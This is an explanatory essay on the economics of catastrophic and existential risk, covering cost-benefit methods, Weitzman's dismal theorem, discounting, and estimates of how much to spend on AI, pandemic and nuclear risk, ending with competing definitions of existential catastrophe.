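In *Catastrophe*, Posner often had no reliable probability for a disaster, so he used a method he called "inverse cost-benefit analysis". He divided what society spends each year on preventing the disaster by the loss it would cause. The result is the annual probability at which spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability seems much higher, society is probably spending too little.

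For an asteroid that kills everyone, Posner took six billion deaths, doubled the number to allow for future lives, and valued each life at $50,000, for a total loss of $600 trillion. Spending on the problem was about $4 million a year, which implies a probability of 1 in 150 million. This is close to the estimated frequency of such impacts, so the spending looked about right. For the two-kilometre asteroid, he valued 1.5 billion lives at $2 million each, a loss of $3 quadrillion. The same spending then implies a probability of 1 in 750 million. The estimated probability is about 3,000 times higher, so Posner concluded that the world should spend more.

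In these calculations, killing a quarter of humanity counts as five times as bad as killing everyone, because Posner cut the value of a life a hundredfold for risks below one in a million. Parson finds none of his arguments for this persuasive. At $5 million per life, a person would pay $5 to remove a one-in-a-million risk and 50 cents to remove a one-in-ten-million risk, so the payment already shrinks with the risk. If Posner had used $2 million per life throughout, extinction would have cost $24 quadrillion, and spending on the larger asteroid would also have looked too low.

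Doubling the deaths is just as arbitrary. It assumes that only as many people might live in the future as were alive in 2004, whereas Bostrom's estimate of future lives on Earth alone would multiply the death toll by more than a million.

Parson also objects that the method leaves out what the money can achieve. The right amount to spend on prevention is zero if nothing can prevent the disaster, however large the expected loss, and small if a cheap measure would remove the danger. Posner's method can therefore suggest that society has neglected a risk, but it can't determine how much to spend.

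The collider example shows how much the results can depend on the assumed probability of disaster. Posner's initial figures gave the collider a net benefit of $400 million before counting the risk of destroying the Earth. With a probability of 1 in 10 million per year, that risk costs about $500 million over ten years, so the collider should not be built. With the European team's limit, the risk costs only $10 million and the collider is worthwhile. Parson doubts that such calculations could settle the matter, because people disagree about how much danger to accept for the sake of knowledge. He has a similar doubt about bioterrorism, where the main drawbacks of prevention are restrictions on civil and scientific freedom. These difficulties would remain even if the worst case were a hundred million deaths instead of extinction.

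### Why catastrophes cannot be valued one at a time

Posner assessed each risk separately, as agencies usually do. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) show that this can give the wrong answer when the disasters or the costs of preventing them are large.

In their simplest example, people consume 1 unit today and will consume 1 unit later if nothing goes wrong. Two catastrophes are certain to happen unless people prevent them, and each would halve later consumption. Well-being in each period is −1/*C*, where *C* is consumption, so the same loss lowers well-being more when people are poorer. People would give up as much as 40% of their consumption in both periods to prevent either catastrophe alone, but they would give up at most 60% to prevent both, which is less than the 80% reached by adding the two separate amounts.

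Now suppose that preventing each one costs 35%. Taken alone, each is worth preventing, because 40% is more than 35%. The totals are different:

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total well-being |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.4225 | 0.4225 | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent one and accept the other, because paying for the first precaution leaves people poorer, and paying for the second would then do them more harm than good.

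Small projects can have the same effect if there are enough of them. In another example, society faces many independent catastrophes. It would pay 2% of consumption to prevent any one of them, and each costs 1.5% to prevent. Martin and Pindyck calculate that it should prevent 17 and then stop. Society also cannot start with the worst catastrophe and work down the list. They describe a case with three catastrophes in which preventing the first offers the best return by itself, but the best policy is to prevent the other two.

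This corrects cost-benefit analysis without giving a reason to abandon it, but it applies to extinction only with care. In the two-catastrophe example, the second catastrophe raises the amount people would pay to prevent the first, from 33% to 40%, because it would leave them poorer and make any further loss more painful. Thorstad found that other extinction risks have the opposite effect, making it less valuable to prevent any one of them, since the people saved may soon die of something else. An analyst who simply increased the damage in Martin and Pindyck's example to 100% would miss this reversal. The formula would also fail, because −1/*C* goes to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero.

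### What a statistical life leaves out

If the value of a statistical life is $10 million, 10,000 people would pay $1,000 each to prevent one death among them on average. That doesn't mean any of them would pay $10 million to avoid certain death, and most couldn't. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) cites a study that put the value of a statistical life at $8.4 million but the amount a person would pay to avoid certain death at $447,000.

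The limit applies to each person's chance of dying, not to the number of people who would die together. A 1-in-10,000 chance of extinction gives everyone the same personal risk as a fairly dangerous job, so the usual value of $10 million per life still applies. The difficulty arises when someone multiplies that value by 8 billion people and calls the result the price of extinction. The total, $80 quadrillion, is hundreds of times what the world produces in a year. Nobody could pay it, and it is meaningful only when multiplied by a small probability.

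Martin and Pindyck's model shows what happens if we ignore this limit. They use the value of a statistical life to work out what drop in consumption would be as bad as dying. With typical figures, death is equivalent to losing seven-eighths of one's consumption, and a pandemic that kills 5% of people is as bad as a 26% fall in consumption for everyone. If we extend the formula to a disaster that kills everyone, the result is that extinction is only as bad as everyone losing seven-eighths of their consumption. For the average American in 2017, that would have meant living on about $5,100 a year, as a great many people already do. The model was not meant for this case. Martin and Pindyck say their method is appropriate because even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying.

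The value of a statistical life also does not depend on whether people die together. A 1-in-10,000 chance that everyone dies and a separate 1-in-10,000 risk to each person both involve 800,000 expected deaths, and people concerned only with their own safety would pay the same to remove either. But the separate risks would kill about 800,000 people without ending humanity, whereas the shared risk would probably kill nobody but might end the species.

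Growiec and Prettner explain why this could matter even to someone with no interest in the distant future. Suppose that each year people have a 1% chance of dying from individual causes and humanity has a 0.1% chance of extinction. A selfish person faces a combined risk of about 1.1% and has no reason to care which part kills her. If she also cares about her family line, and births replace deaths, then only the 0.1% threatens it, because extinction would leave no descendants to continue it. An agency that infers the value of life from the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs will miss this concern. It could separately ask people what they would pay for humanity to survive, and still use ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

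### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman found a different problem, which arises even if everyone agrees on how to value a small risk of death. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that the worst outcomes can overwhelm everything else in a cost-benefit analysis. He called this result the "dismal theorem". The reasoning has four steps:

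1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. If well-being is −1/*C*, people whose consumption falls to a tenth of today's level value an extra unit 100 times as much.
2. Suppose future economic growth follows a bell curve, and we know how spread out it is. Terrible outcomes are then so rare that they have little effect on the average.
3. In practice, we have to estimate the spread from limited data, and it may be much larger than we think. Allowing for this gives the curve a "fat tail", in which the probability of extreme outcomes falls much more slowly.
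4. As outcomes get worse, the value of an extra unit of consumption rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of that extra unit is therefore infinite.

Taken literally, this means people today should give up almost anything to guarantee slightly more consumption in the future. More data doesn't help, because any finite amount leaves the tail fat.

Weitzman kept the implied sacrifice finite by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. He derived this minimum from a quantity he compared to the "value of statistical civilization". If that value is 100 times annual consumption per person, the minimum is about 1% of today's consumption; if it is 1,000 times, about 0.1%. The implied sacrifice still grows without limit as the assumed value of civilisation rises.

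The possibility of extinction keeps Weitzman's answer finite, and the answer then depends on how bad extinction is. Two economists who agree about climate science could still reach very different conclusions if one values only people alive now and the other values every future generation.

In his climate example, he estimated a roughly 5% chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a roughly 1% chance that it would warm by more than 20°C. He called these figures "wildly uncertain" and argued that such uncertainty is a reason to take extreme outcomes more seriously.

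The climate economist Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only under limited conditions on uncertainty and attitudes to risk. The value of extra consumption must keep rising steeply as consumption approaches zero, and very large spreads must not be too improbable at the outset. An economist who rejects either condition can get a finite answer.

Weitzman had anticipated this response. Economists can always remove the infinity by cutting off the worst outcomes or capping how bad they can be, but their answer may then depend on where they set the limit. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was "far more committed" to his basic ideas than to the technical details.

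The critics are right that nobody should base policy on the infinite result. It could justify devoting the entire economy to each of climate change, pandemics and AI, which is impossible for the reason Martin and Pindyck give. But Weitzman's more modest point is still a problem for anyone who wants cost-benefit analysis to give a definite answer about extinction. It also shows that risk analysts can't avoid fanaticism just by leaving out future generations. A tiny probability dominates Weitzman's calculation because the survivors would be so desperately poor, rather than because so many lives are at stake, as in the longtermist version.

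### Discounting the later centuries

Cost-benefit analysts normally give less weight to benefits that arrive later. Andrew Leigh says in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) that much of economics uses discount rates of 3% to 5% a year. The table shows how many future lives saved would count the same as one life saved today.

| Years from now | At 1% a year | At 3% a year | At 5% a year |
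|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 19 | 132 |
| 200 | 7.3 | 369 | 17,000 |
| 500 | 145 | 2.6 million | 39 billion |

Leigh points out that at a discount rate of 5% a year, Christopher Columbus's life would count for more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today. He thinks few people would accept this, and that discounting makes more sense for income than for lives. Income is discounted because money invested today earns a return and because an extra dollar matters less to richer people. Neither reason implies that a death matters less because it happens later.

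At a constant discount rate, even an endless future has a finite value. If every year is equally good, the whole future is worth about 33 times the first year at 3%, or 20 times at 5%. This is why Greaves and MacAskill think even a modest discount on future welfare would defeat their argument.

Extinction risk is itself a good reason to discount future benefits, because people may not be there to enjoy them. But it supports a much lower rate, since Ord's estimate of one in six per century amounts to about 0.18% a year.

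Growiec and Prettner think that the greater the risk of extinction, the more people discount the future, and the less reason they have to invest in preventing extinction. This paradox is plausible for precautions that take decades to have an effect. But a higher risk also means there is more risk to reduce, and in Thorstad's model of constant risk the two effects cancel exactly, so the paradox is not inevitable.

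### Does extinction differ in kind?

Despite his support for cost-benefit analysis, Leigh argues that extinction "differs in structure, not only in scale". He starts with a standard formula for social welfare and adds a survival term:

*W* = E ∫ *e*^(−*ρt*) × *u*(*c*ₜ) × *S*ₜ d*t*

Here *c*ₜ is consumption at time *t*, *u* is the well-being it produces and *ρ* is the discount rate. The integral adds up well-being over time, and E means the average across possible futures. The new term, *S*ₜ, is 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. A recession lowers *c*ₜ for a few years, until the economy recovers. Extinction sets *S*ₜ to 0 permanently, so the total includes no well-being after that point.

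We can use the formula to compare extinction with other losses. The table gives each loss in years of present well-being, assuming that life would otherwise continue at today's level indefinitely.

| Event | Loss at a 3% discount rate | Loss at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being falls by 10% for five years | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Well-being falls by 20% permanently | 6.7 | 200 |
| Extinction | 33 | 1,000 |

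Extinction is five times as bad as the permanent 20% fall at either rate. Lowering the rate greatly widens the gap between permanent and temporary losses, but it doesn't make extinction any worse relative to other permanent losses. Leigh allows that a catastrophe humanity could never recover from might belong in the same category as extinction.

Risk analysis already covers permanent losses too. When a person dies, her survival term drops to zero permanently, and agencies routinely put a value on that risk. Leigh's formula applies the method economists use for individuals to the whole species.

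Another reason for the abrupt switch from 1 to 0 is that the formula includes consumption but not the number of people. A war that killed 99% of humanity and left the survivors as rich as before would therefore count as no loss. If we multiply well-being by population, we no longer need *S*ₜ, because a population of zero already makes the total zero. Extinction is then the end of a scale of losses, but Parfit's two wars can still differ greatly in how bad they are, because the chance of recovery may fall steeply as the number of survivors approaches zero.

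The survival term therefore seems to fit the limiting-case view rather than refute it, but extinction does add a complication. An economist comparing a recession with a boom needs to know only which is better and by how much, whereas to compare life with extinction she also has to decide how good it is to exist at all. Martin and Pindyck's formula for well-being, −1/*C*, is always negative, so giving extinction a value of zero would make it an improvement. She can avoid this by adding a constant to the formula. For people alive today, she can estimate the constant from what they pay to stay alive. People who would never exist have no such behaviour to observe, so she has to make an ethical judgement about whether their absence is a loss.

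The judgement about whether to count future generations matters more when the discount rate is low. Suppose everyone alive has 40 years left, and a person-affecting economist counts only those years. At a discount rate of 3%, she would put the loss from extinction at 23 years of present well-being per person, while a colleague who counts all future generations would put it at 33. At 0.1%, their estimates would be 39 and 1,000 years.

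## How much prevention is justified if only people alive today count?

Two economists can disagree widely about how bad extinction would be and still want the same budget for preventing it, as long as saving people alive today is already worth the money. Shulman and Thornley think this is roughly true of US government spending to prevent nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters.

### A $400 billion programme

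Ord estimates a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics, and a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%. The remaining 17% risk is equivalent to 1.85% per decade if the risk is the same in every decade. Shulman and Thornley assume that any of these disasters would kill at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people. An average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

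Their programme includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that looks for unfamiliar pathogens in wastewater, arms control, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to cut the ten-year risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They then work out what that is worth to Americans:

1. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 points cuts each American's risk of death by 5/9 of that, or about 0.055 points.
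2. Across 330 million people, this saves about 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the government pays at the start and the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting at 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

The programme is therefore worth about 1.6 times what it costs. Most of the Americans it would save have already been born, so about 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to people alive in 2025, which by itself exceeds the programme's cost. The calculation leaves out people in other countries and disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people.

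### Which inputs matter most?

The table changes the inputs to see how much each one affects the result.

| Change to the calculation | Benefit | Benefit divided by cost |
|---|---|---|
| No change | $646 billion | 1.6 |
| Count only Americans alive today | $517 billion | 1.3 |
| Value each healthy year of life at $100,000 instead of each life at $7 million | $412 billion | 1.03 |
| Discount at 3% | $945 billion | 2.4 |
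| Value each life at $11.8 million | $1.1 trillion | 2.7 |
| Cut the risk by 0.5 points | $3.2 trillion | 8 |
| Cut the risk by 0.01 points | $65 billion | 0.16 |
| Cut the risk by 0.5 points, at $11.8 million per life and 3% | $8 trillion | 20 |

Shulman and Thornley think the last row is closest to the truth. But the result depends most on the size of the cut in risk, which is also the input with the least evidence behind it. The Department of Transportation's highest value for a life is little more than twice its lowest, whereas reasonable people could disagree about the cut by a factor of 50. With the other inputs at their cautious values, the programme breaks even at a cut of about 0.06 points.

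Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking us to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our evidence about this one. The programme has to prevent a catastrophe in only one of every thousand. Nobody has measured how vaccines or wastewater monitoring affect the probability of 5 billion deaths, though one in a thousand does sound like a low bar.

Biosecurity accounts for about $300 billion of the programme's listed costs, which total about $320 billion. The next table shows what share of each risk the spending on it would have to remove to break even, assuming a value of $7 million per life, a 7% discount rate and Ord's probabilities.

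| Part of the programme | Cost | Risk per decade | Share of the risk it must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | $300 billion | 0.30% | 15% |
| AI safety and governance | $10 billion | 1.05% | 0.15% |
| Nuclear risk | $10 billion | 0.51% | 0.3% |

The spending on AI and nuclear risk would be justified even if it reduced those risks only slightly. Biosecurity spending would have to reduce risk by much more, but 15% is probably an overestimate of the reduction needed, because Ord's 3% risk estimate leaves out engineered pandemics that kill billions without being existential.

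Shulman and Thornley also argue for biosecurity on grounds that don't depend on estimating the risk of an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the annual chance of another from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the biosecurity measures cost. This is probably the firmest part of their case, but the margin is thin, and the measures would have to prevent almost a fifth of such pandemics to justify their cost.

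### Do newer risk estimates change the answer?

Ord published his estimates in 2020. For AI, Shulman and Thornley also cite a 2022 survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the same median for a similar question in a larger 2023 survey. The mean was much higher, at 16.2%, because some researchers gave very high estimates.

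The table converts several newer forecasts to a risk per decade, assuming that the risk stays constant. Shulman and Thornley took the figures for nuclear war and engineered pathogens from the forecasting website Metaculus in 2025. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the researchers' mean for extinction within 100 years. The other two figures come from Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, updated April 2026). "Superforecasters" are people with unusually good records of prediction.

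| Forecaster | Event | Forecast | Risk per decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 2025 | Thermonuclear war | 11% by 2070 | 2.6% |
| Metaculus, 2025 | Engineered pathogen cuts world population by at least 10% | 7.6% by 2100 | 1.1% |
| Metaculus, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from any cause | 5% by 2100 | 0.7% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (mean) | Extinction from AI | 14.4% within 100 years | 1.5% |
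| Superforecasters | Extinction from AI | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.05% |

These events all differ somewhat from the one Shulman and Thornley have in mind. Metaculus would count a war with as few as 30 nuclear explosions, and a 10% fall in population means about 800 million deaths, not 5 billion. Metaculus forecasters may also underestimate the risk of extinction, since anyone who predicts it correctly won't be alive to receive the points.

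The four steps above don't use the total risk, which matters only because it limits how much the programme could achieve. On Ord's figures, a cut of 0.1 percentage points removes about 5% of the risk. If the programme removed the same share of the 0.7% risk of extinction or near-extinction, it would save about 123,000 American lives in expectation. Those lives are worth about $440 billion at $7 million each, discounted at 7%, so the programme would only just pass. At $11.8 million each and a 3% discount rate, they are worth about $1.1 trillion.

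The superforecasters' estimate is far too low to justify spending $400 billion on AI alone. But the programme spends only $10 billion on AI, and cutting the risk they estimate by less than 2% would be enough to justify that.

### How far should the spending go?

Shulman and Thornley test whether one programme is worth its cost, whereas the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) looks for the best amount to spend in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the United States produces per person in a year. Jones compares this with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%.

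In his model, people spend a share *x* of their income on safety every year for ten years. AI then either kills everyone or becomes safe. The risk that remains is:

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*x*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α describes how effective the spending is. Jones's baseline is a 1% risk, half of it removable, and he assumes that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. People should increase *x* until the last dollar spent reduces the risk by an amount they value at one dollar. Even with no weight on future generations, the optimal spending in the model is 15.8% of GDP every year.

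| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Share of the removable risk it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 80% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 33% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 15% |
| Each life worth $5 million | 8.3% | 44% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 87% |

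Jones also ran the model with 10 million random combinations of assumptions. The best spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. With the other assumptions at their baseline values, the best spending is zero unless the risk over the decade exceeds about 0.24%. Metaculus forecasters attribute about 3 points of their 5% to AI, or 0.4% per decade. The best spending in the model is about 6% of GDP at that risk and zero at the superforecasters' 0.05%.

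Jones's 15.8% is more than a hundred times the $40 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley propose, though he is much less optimistic than they are about what money can do. On his baseline, $400 billion would cut the risk by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth of what they assume. His budget is larger because he increases spending until the last dollar is barely worth spending, while they propose only one programme.

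That makes his result sensitive to how quickly the returns diminish, which nobody knows for sums this large. Even 1% of US GDP is nearly $300 billion a year. In Jones's formula, extra money always buys some extra safety, but real research also needs trained people and good ideas. His model strongly supports spending much more than we do now, though it gives only weak support for any particular percentage.

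Growiec and Prettner recommend even larger sums, but their "benevolent social planner" adds up discounted well-being indefinitely, so future generations do count. They imagine AI taking over the economy and raising growth from 1.75% to 30% a year, with some chance of killing everyone at once. The risk that the planner would accept in exchange for the growth depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number called θ. With a discount rate of 3%, the results are:

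| θ | What extra consumption is worth | Highest acceptable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each doubling adds the same well-being, without limit | 45% |
| 1.5 | Well-being approaches a ceiling | 0.28% |
| 2 | Well-being approaches a ceiling faster | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which fits most studies of how individuals behave. They admit that individual behaviour may be a poor guide to how much extinction risk humanity should accept. The first two rows differ by a factor of 160, which is a large difference to base on evidence that may not apply.

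Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop the technology, and ask how much consumption the planner would give up to make it safe. Even with θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To remove a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance fifty years later, the planner would give up at least 10%. They associate these low risks with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, a well-known sceptic. However, the calculation starts after an AI takeover, which has only a 0.5% chance in their illustration of his views, so someone who agreed with LeCun would give up far less today.

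### Why longtermism overshoots

A longtermist could add future lives to any of these calculations, but Shulman and Thornley think governments shouldn't, because the resulting policy would go much further than most citizens want. Bostrom counted only lives on Earth and calculated that cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point was worth 100 million lives. At $7 million per life, that is $700 trillion, or about 25 years of US output.

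A government that believed this would have little reason to stop at vaccines. Shulman and Thornley suggest it might pay researchers large salaries to stay out of dangerous fields, and might build sealed colonies deep underground where people would train to rebuild civilisation. To pay for this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks. They expect voters would soon remove such a government. They also advise longtermists not to show governments calculations like the one above, which applies an official value of life to future lives, a purpose agencies never intended.

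Counting future people justifies extreme spending on prevention only if their expected number is astronomical. In Thorstad's model with a constant one-in-six risk per century, the expected number of future lives is 50 billion, about six times the number of people alive now. Someone who counted all of those lives would want to spend more than Shulman and Thornley propose, but would have no reason to sacrifice the rest of the economy.

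Longtermists don't always want bigger budgets than people who count only those alive today. Greaves and Tarsney think that minimal longtermism might justify spending less than 2% of world GDP, while Jones calculates that self-interest alone would justify spending 15.8% of GDP. The total can depend more on how well people expect the money to work than on whose lives they count.

### Would a cost-benefit policy reduce risk by almost as much?

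Shulman and Thornley think a cost-benefit policy would reduce existential risk by "almost as much" as a strong longtermist one, for two reasons. The best ways to prevent extinction, such as AI safety research and better biosecurity, are also good ways to save people now alive, and each precaution leaves less risk for the next one to reduce.

In their example, there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, but adding the second removes only another 0.25.

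That is still more than the 0.1 points they expect from their entire programme, so a longtermist would want it. Precautions can also make each other more useful. A network that detects a new virus does little good unless someone can produce a vaccine or distribute masks.

Shulman and Thornley don't estimate how large the remaining gap would be, but Jones's model gives some idea. On his baseline, a policy that counts only the living removes 67% of the removable risk, and one that also counts a single future generation removes 87%. If spending reduces risk less effectively, the first policy removes only 15%. In a third of his random runs it removes nothing, whereas a longtermist who believed in 10¹⁶ future lives would still pay for any available reduction. The claim that counting only the living justifies "almost as much" prevention is therefore true when safety is fairly cheap, but can be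 badly wrong when it is expensive.

Their claim is more convincing about what to fund next than about how much prevention to fund in total. They wrote that the world was spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. When spending is that low, people who value the future very differently can easily agree on what to fund next. Cooperation between countries would extend that agreement to more expensive measures, because a $1 trillion measure that is too expensive for the United States alone could be a bargain for a group of countries that shared the cost.

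Shulman and Thornley want longtermists to accept the limits of cost-benefit analysis permanently, in private as well as in public. If longtermists planned to ask for more once the cheap measures were in place, other citizens would have good reason to keep them out of policymaking, and both groups would lose the precautions they agree on.

### Nuclear war and refuges

The two approaches also rank some risks differently. Ord estimates that full-scale nuclear war has a 5% chance of happening this century but only a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because humanity would probably recover.

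| Threat | Chance of a global catastrophe this century | Chance of an existential catastrophe this century |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | At least 3% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 5% | 0.1% |

Nuclear war makes up more than a quarter of the risk in the middle column and less than 1% in the last. An analyst who wants to save living people would therefore give it a much larger share of the budget than a longtermist would. Shulman and Thornley think moving money from preventing nuclear war to work on AI and pandemics would make little difference to existential risk, because a cost-benefit policy would already have paid for the best work on those two risks. A nuclear war could also leave the survivors more vulnerable to other existential catastrophes, which gives longtermists another reason to prevent it.

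Refuges are harder to justify if only people alive today count. A refuge might greatly reduce the chance that a disaster is permanent, but it would save hardly any of these people, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test.

Shulman and Thornley's solution is to include "altruistic willingness to pay", which is what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments. They take the idea from the legal scholars Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein. US agencies have sometimes done this already. When the Department of Justice assessed rules on access to buildings, it considered what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans would pay an average of $5 a year to protect humanity's long-term future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on it, which Shulman and Thornley think is enough for extensive refuges.

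Some economists object to counting altruism this way because people who care about others' benefits usually care about others' costs too, and the two should cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations will not pay for refuges built today, so they have no costs to set against the benefits. Another objection is that charities, rather than governments, should pay for people's moral causes. But many people would contribute only if they knew that others were contributing too, which a government can guarantee.

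The $5 is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figure. The median American surveyed by Coleman and colleagues wanted the world to spend 11% of its income on extinction risks, but it is easy to be generous in a survey. If citizens were willing to pay that much, a government that counted their altruism could end up close to a longtermist budget, but with the consent of the people paying for it.

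### Which precautions need the far future?

Baum looked for precautions that people might want even without altruism towards distant generations. In one study he cites, people discounted lives saved in 100 years at 8% a year, so they valued one life saved today as much as about 2,200 saved a century later. The table lists some of his examples alongside more drastic measures that might be worthwhile only for the sake of the far future.

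| Threat | Precaution with other benefits | Drastic measure |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental change | Efficient buildings, which save money | Moving the whole world economy off fossil fuels and other pollutants |
| New technologies | Rules that cover several technologies at once | Giving up a technology altogether |
| War | Peacemaking, which also helps economies grow | Immediate nuclear disarmament |
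| Pandemics | Better public health systems | Permanently blockading island countries |
| Natural disasters | Food stockpiles, which also help in smaller disasters | Refuges that don't depend on the Earth's surface |

Baum thought that precautions people already have reason to want could remove a large part of the total risk, "probably a large majority". He didn't calculate this, but asked other researchers to do so. His claim may well be true of pandemics and natural disasters, where ordinary health services and emergency planning also help in the worst cases. He was right that it is easier to persuade people to insulate their houses than to care about the year 3000.

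His conclusion is harder to apply to new technologies. Ord estimates that AI and engineered pandemics account for most of the existential risk this century, so most of the threats on Baum's list could together make up less than half of the risk. If rules and safety research were not enough, the remaining option would be to give up a technology that could also cure diseases and make people richer. Baum himself says that such a sacrifice may be justifiable only by the benefits to the far future.

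### Would people alive today accept the gamble?

Jones has also studied whether people should develop an AI that would bring rapid growth but might kill everyone. In slides summarising the results, Jones (2025) reports that people for whom each doubling of consumption adds the same well-being would accept a 33% risk. More cautious people would accept 2% or less, because they gain little from becoming richer and would lose a lot by dying. So far, these results agree fairly well with longtermism, at least for cautious people.

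The answer changes if AI can also cure cancer and heart disease. Even very cautious people would then accept a risk of about 25% in exchange for halving the death rate. Suppose someone has 40 years left, and halving the death rate would give her 80. If she accepts a 25% chance of immediate death, she can expect 0.75 × 80, or 60 years. That is better for her than 40 years, since it makes no difference to her whether cancer or AI kills her.

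For a longtermist, the difference between a risk of cancer and a risk of extinction is enormous. Cancer doesn't threaten humanity's survival, whereas accepting a 25% chance of extinction would sacrifice a quarter of the future's expected value to give one generation longer lives. The longtermist would rather wait until the technology was safer, even if everyone now alive died before it arrived. Bostrom described this conflict between speed and safety in 2003.

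Jones's two results are compatible because his model of safety spending assumes that someone will build the AI. Someone who cares only about the living could support a huge budget for AI safety and still oppose a long delay. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that very cautious regulation could deny present citizens life-extending technologies, and they count this among the burdens of a strong longtermist policy. Their case for agreement is therefore much stronger for vaccines and safety research than for postponing a dangerous technology that might save people alive today.

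## Should an existential risk be defined by lost potential or by extinction?

If a contented society never developed further technology, that would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but other researchers would say that humanity had avoided one. Bostrom and these researchers could agree on every fact about that future and still disagree, because they define the term differently.

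### The main definitions

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He meant the potential to become posthuman. In 2013, he judged potential by technological maturity instead and reworded the definition. Extinction now had to be "premature", so a species that died out after achieving most of what it could would count as a success. The potential also had to be for "desirable future development".

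In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction would destroy that potential, and so would a collapse from which civilisation never recovered or an inescapable dystopia.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) proposed a definition based on expected value instead of potential. They define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where value means whatever we care about.

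A researcher could also define existential risk by extinction alone, but she would have to decide whose extinction counts. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) thinks the disappearance of the human species need not be a disaster if beings just as intelligent and sentient take its place. The best extinction-only definition she finds is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. Under this definition, it would not be a catastrophe if people left Earth empty and moved to other planets, but it would be if they all died, even if distant aliens survived. Cremer and Kemp would rather study *Homo sapiens*, because researchers can study an existing species empirically and ask living people what future they want.

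Writers also confuse existential risks with existential catastrophes. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who gave certain pandemics a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". They presumably meant causing an existential catastrophe, since any global pandemic carries at least some risk of extinction.

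### Four test cases

The table shows whether four imaginary outcomes count as existential catastrophes under each definition.

| Definition | Nuclear war, with recovery in 1,000 years | Stable, equitable society with no further technology | Lasting global dictatorship | Humans replaced by flourishing successors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction of *Homo sapiens* | No | No | No | Yes |
| Extinction of intelligent life from Earth | No | No | No | No |
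| Bostrom, 2002 and 2013 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ord | No | Yes, if irrevocable and far below our potential | Yes | No |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | Only if recovery looked unlikely | Depends on what humanity would miss | Yes, if escape looked unlikely | No |

The war might kill billions of people, but Bostrom counts dark ages as endurable if temporary, and Ord explicitly excludes "new dark ages for humanity" from his definition. A dark age of a thousand years would last only a millionth of the billion years for which the Earth may stay habitable.

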